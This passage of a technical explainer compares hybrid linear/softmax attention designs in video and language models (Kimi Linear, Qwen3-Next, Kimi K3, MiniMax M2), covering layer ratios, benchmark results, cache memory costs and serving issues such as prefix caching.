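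Zhu and colleagues trained the model for 15 days on 64 H100 GPUs. A faster version generates the compressed form of a one-minute video in 34 seconds on a single RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. They report visual quality comparable to large open models at up to 36 times the throughput, but the comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the attention mechanism.

*SANA-Streaming* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) edits video as it arrives, in chunks of frames. In the plotted attention maps, the softmax heads mostly attend to nearby tokens, while the linear heads spread their weights too widely. With only linear attention, the video flickered at the boundaries between chunks. The model therefore has softmax blocks at regular intervals among its Gated DeltaNet blocks. Each softmax block sees only the current chunk, a few recent ones and the first chunk of the video, so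 its memory use stays constant.

Their linear blocks keep a normaliser, unlike most recent versions, but they update it with the delta rule too, so it cannot keep growing when the state stops changing. The hybrid needs 5.56 gigabytes of memory for long videos and runs 3.7 times as fast as a version with softmax attention in every block. It edits 1280 × 704 video at 24 frames per second on one RTX 5090. Here the linear blocks carry the long-range memory and the softmax blocks handle what is nearby, whereas in the language models the linear layers fell furthest behind on exact recall over long distances.

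## Deployed models: why most keep some softmax layers

Large language models divide the work between softmax and linear layers in the opposite way to SANA-Streaming. Most of their layers are linear, and the rest are softmax layers, which can look up any earlier token exactly.

### Three linear layers to one softmax layer

In the September 2025 post *Qwen3-Next*, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced a model with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers and softmax attention in the rest. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi Linear, whose linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention, the version with a separate forget gate for each feature. Both companies have since used the same pattern in much larger models.

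| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Linear layer | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion (3 billion) | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion (3 billion) | Kimi Delta Attention | 7 of 27 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion (17 billion) | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 |

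All four are mixture-of-experts models. Their feed-forward layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones a single token uses.

*Qwen3.5* (2026) traces the model's design to Qwen3-Next, and *Qwen3.5 아키텍처 종합 리뷰*, a Korean review of the architecture by dimensionstp, gives its ratio as three to one. For K3, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, took the layer list from the configuration file. K3's softmax layers are every fourth layer from 4 to 92, plus the final layer, 93.

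A model could instead mix softmax and linear heads within each layer. In Kimi Linear, Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot used only one type of attention per layer because this is simpler to run and trains more stably.

### Why one layer in four may be enough

A softmax layer adds what it retrieves, such as a name, to the current token's vector, where every later layer can use it. Linear layers can also prepare the keys that a softmax layer searches. For the induction pattern, the key at each position must carry information about the preceding token, and a linear layer or its short convolution can supply that information.

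In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small recurrent model with a state of 64 numbers had an error of 0.994 on exact retrieval. Adding one softmax layer reduced the error to 0.000. The second model also had more memory, because a softmax layer keeps a cache that grows with the text. This cache removes the limit that a fixed state places on recall, and one layer is enough to provide it.

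Chains of lookups are harder. Suppose a text mentions Mary's employer on one page and the employer's home city on another, and the model has to name the city. It must first find the employer, then use it to search for the city. If both searches happen in one pass through the model, the second needs a later softmax layer than the first. A 27-layer softmax model has plenty of layers for such chains, while Kimi Linear has only seven softmax layers. The limit is looser if the model writes out the intermediate step, because each new token gets its own pass.

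Zhang and colleagues chose their ratio by testing models with 16 layers and 653 million active parameters, all trained with the same amount of computation. The validation text was a different kind of text from the training text.

| Linear to softmax | Softmax layers (of 16) | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 | 16 | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1:1 | 8 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3:1 | 4 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
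| 7:1 | 2 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15:1 | 1 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

The best and worst validation scores are only 0.03 nats apart, and 3:1 beats 7:1 by less than 0.01, which another training run might reverse. Perplexity is also a poor guide to this choice, as the recall scores of Wang and colleagues showed. The table has no model without softmax layers, but with a single softmax layer left, validation perplexity was already worse than with softmax attention throughout.

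### What the remaining cache costs

The softmax layers in Kimi Linear and K3 use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the key-value cache. For each token, an MLA layer stores one short vector that all its heads share, and it rebuilds each head's key and value from that vector. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, an MLA layer in K3 stores 576 numbers (1,152 bytes) per token, while ordinary softmax attention with K3's 96 heads of dimension 128 would store 49,152 bytes, about 43 times as much.

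Each linear layer in K3 stores 96 states of 128 × 128 numbers and a small cache for its convolutions. Together, the 69 linear layers take 232 megabytes per request, whatever the length of the text. The next table uses these sizes, assuming two bytes per number, to compare K3 with a version that has MLA in all 93 layers.

| Tokens | MLA in all layers | K3's hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 GB | 0.26 GB | none |
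| 10,000 | 1.07 GB | 0.51 GB | 2.1 times |
| 100,000 | 10.7 GB | 3.0 GB | 3.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 107 GB | 27.9 GB | 3.8 times |

The hybrid needs more memory than an all-softmax version for texts of up to about 2,900 tokens. For longer texts it needs less, but by a factor of at most 93/24, or about 3.9, because its 24 softmax layers add 27,648 bytes for every token. Llama-3-70B adds about twelve times as much per token.

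Compression with MLA saves far more memory than the linear layers do. Without either, 93 softmax layers would need 4.6 terabytes for a million tokens. MLA reduces that to 107 gigabytes, and replacing 69 of the layers with linear ones reduces it further, to 28 gigabytes.

### Kimi Linear and its softmax baseline

Kimi Linear is the most useful evidence because Zhang and colleagues also trained a softmax model with the same recipe. They compared three models, each with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The softmax model uses MLA in every layer. The other two are hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other, Kimi Linear, with Kimi Delta Attention. All three have the same number of layers and were trained with the same optimiser on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, first on texts of 4,096 tokens and later on longer ones.

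The table gives a selection of the scores, in percent. The long-context tests use texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Softmax (MLA) | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *After pretraining* | | | |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
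| *After instruction training* | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| *Long context* | | | |
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA (searching code) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
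| Average of all eight long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The Kimi Linear abstract claims a sizeable margin over softmax attention on every task, which overstates the results. Kimi Linear led on 13 of 14 tests after pretraining and tied on the other. It led on 10 of 12 after instruction training and on 5 of 8 with long contexts. Many of the leads are about one point, and each design seems to have had only one pretraining run, so the consistency across tests is better evidence than any single score.

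The hybrid's lead on RULER is the most relevant to sharp retrieval. Its lead is even larger on MRCR, which tests retrieval of one particular item among several similar ones in a long conversation. Lindqvist and Orvieto's purely linear models scored near zero on tests with many similar keys, so the softmax layers are probably responsible for the hybrid's success here.

The long-context lead also depended on position encoding. Zhang and colleagues left it out of the softmax layers, reasoning that the linear layers already encode order because older writes have faded more. An otherwise identical hybrid with the usual rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by a position-dependent angle, averaged 51.8 on the long-context tests, slightly below the softmax model. The choice of linear layer also mattered, because the Gated DeltaNet hybrid fell behind softmax attention at long lengths.

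Before building the large models, the team tested the linear layers on synthetic tasks with up to 2,048 tokens, such as writing random tokens in reverse order. Kimi Delta Attention did best, and it learned the reversal and recall tasks much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Lindqvist and Orvieto found the opposite ranking when a single large layer copied 4,096 tokens, where the many fading features hurt Kimi Delta Attention. The tests differ in length, depth and task, so the advantage of separate forget gates on exact copying remains doubtful.

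Zhang and colleagues trained the hybrid and softmax models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using identical settings. The hybrid's accuracy on the training problems rose faster, and the gap kept widening. Two held-out tests showed a similar pattern.

The training recipe probably favoured softmax attention, if it favoured either design. In a separate series of smaller models, the team tuned the training settings for softmax attention at each size and then reused them for the hybrid. Even so, the comparison covers only one recipe. It is good evidence that a hybrid can match softmax attention, but not that linear layers could do so alone, because none of the 48-billion-parameter models has only linear layers.

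Zhang and colleagues report that the hybrid uses up to 75 percent less cache than the softmax model. The saving comes from the three quarters of its layers that no longer have a growing cache. Zhang and colleagues also report that the hybrid generates text 3.98 times as fast as the softmax model with 128,000 tokens of context and 6.3 times as fast with a million, when each output token takes 1.84 milliseconds.

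A model that still reads a quarter of the cache can be at most about four times as fast on a single request. The rest of the 6.3-fold speed-up comes from the smaller cache, which lets one machine serve more requests at once. The paper calls this larger speed-up theoretical. Reading the prompt speeds up less than generation. The two models take about the same time for prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but the hybrid is 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million.

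### MiniMax's return to softmax attention

On 30 October 2025, the day Moonshot's paper appeared, MiniMax, another Chinese company, explained why it had given up linear attention. Its models Text-01 and M1 had combined softmax layers with Lightning Attention, which implements a 2022 form of linear attention with less memory traffic. Its next model, M2, uses softmax attention in all 62 layers (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*).

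In *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax (2025) reports that the hybrid looked as good as softmax attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU, a mathematics test and LongBench. Small hybrid models also seemed to match softmax attention. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several facts. The team built substitute measurements for this weakness and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match softmax attention on them, but did not check whether the match would hold at a still larger scale.

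MiniMax published no scores, model sizes or layer ratios for these comparisons, so outsiders can't tell how large the deficit was. The only weakness it names in the model's answers is multi-hop reasoning, which is plausible for a hybrid because chains of exact lookups need several softmax layers in sequence. Kimi Linear's results faintly hint at the same problem. It trailed softmax attention on three long-context tests, including Frames, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, but the gap on Frames was only 1.7 points. MiniMax's experience was with Lightning Attention, which is older than Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, so it may not carry over to them.

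Much of the post is about how difficult it is to compare attention designs. Harder tasks need far more computation before a difference between two designs becomes statistically clear, and some problems appear only in large models. MiniMax had serious problems with numerical precision while training M1 with reinforcement learning, and it considers linear attention far more sensitive to low-precision numbers than softmax attention. It adds that linear attention complicates prefix caching, which reuses work on text that several requests share. Linear attention also complicates speculative decoding, in which a model guesses several tokens ahead and discards the wrong ones, because a wrong guess has already changed the state. MiniMax expected engineers to solve these problems.

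MiniMax also tried to turn a trained softmax model into a hybrid in which some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Performance dropped noticeably as texts grew longer. The company found that retrieval and induction heads form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. This is a reason to train hybrids from scratch, as Moonshot did, and it may also help explain why Wan2.1 barely learned after researchers replaced its attention.

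Sparse softmax attention is an alternative to linear attention that also reduces computation. The model keeps every key and value but computes weights only for a selected subset of tokens. VentureBeat reports that MiniMax chose this method for its M3 series.

### Serving hybrids to many users

Prefix caching matters because coding assistants and chat services repeatedly send nearly the same long text to a model. It is easy with softmax attention because the cache only gains entries, so two requests that begin with the same text can share the entries for that part. Linear attention updates its state in place at every token, so a request that continued from a shared state would overwrite it for the others. In September 2025, the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running language models, still listed prefix caching for hybrids as future work (vLLM, 2025).

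*Kimi K3* describes the solution used in SGLang, a competing program. SGLang saves read-only copies of the state at certain points in the text. A new request that shares the text up to one of these points gets its own copy and changes only that. On each of eight GPUs, a copy takes about 54 megabytes, as much as the softmax layers' cache for roughly 2,000 tokens. Saving a copy after every token would therefore take far more memory than the softmax cache. A request can resume only from a saved point.

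The 54-megabyte size implies that SGLang stores each number in the state in four bytes, twice as many as in codepointer's estimate. This higher precision fits MiniMax's warning about precision.

Moonshot contributed a similar solution to vLLM. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, reports that more than 90 percent of input tokens in coding work come from the cache. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $3.00 per million uncached ones, so at a 90 percent rate the average input price is $0.57 per million. MiniMax's objection about caching was therefore right in 2025, but serving programs have since largely solved the problem.

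Speed also depends on new low-level code. As codepointer explains, Moonshot's program processes text in chunks of 16 tokens, so a million-token prompt takes 62,500 sequential state updates instead of a million.

The computation within a chunk divides by the fraction of a feature's content that remains, which can become too small to represent. K3 therefore requires each token to leave at least e⁻⁵, or 0.67 percent, of that content. After 16 tokens at least e⁻⁸⁰ remains, about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, which the number formats that GPUs use for this work can represent. A feature may still lose 99.3 percent of its content in one token, so the limit does not prevent the fast fading that Lindqvist and Orvieto found in Kimi Delta Attention.

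### The largest models have no softmax twin

Hybrids are now common among new open models. hfviewer, a site that catalogues model architectures, found linear-attention layers in 29 percent of the models added in the quarter when K3 appeared, up from almost none a year earlier. That figure counts each model equally, regardless of how many people use it. Some other hybrids combine softmax attention with related layers, such as Mamba in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

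K3 shows that a model with three quarters linear layers can be among the strongest. At its launch in July 2026, it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models Moonshot tested. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 91.2 percent when the surrounding software condensed the text once it reached 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 percent when the model worked with up to a million tokens without condensing. The hybrid evidently copes with very long inputs on such a task, although it did about as well with condensing.

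These results do not isolate the effect of linear attention. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over the model's predecessor, K2. That figure reflects the linear layers together with a new way of passing information between layers, a larger pool of experts and better training data. Speed comparisons have the same problem. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3-Next has more than ten times the throughput of Qwen3-32B on texts longer than 32,000 tokens, but Qwen3-32B also uses about ten times as many parameters for each token.

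Chen and colleagues point out that released models differ in data, recipe and scale as well as architecture, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Kimi Linear, with 48 billion total parameters, appears to be the largest model with a published softmax baseline trained the same way. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are a larger pair by active parameters (those used for each token), with seven billion each. K3 has 104 billion active parameters.
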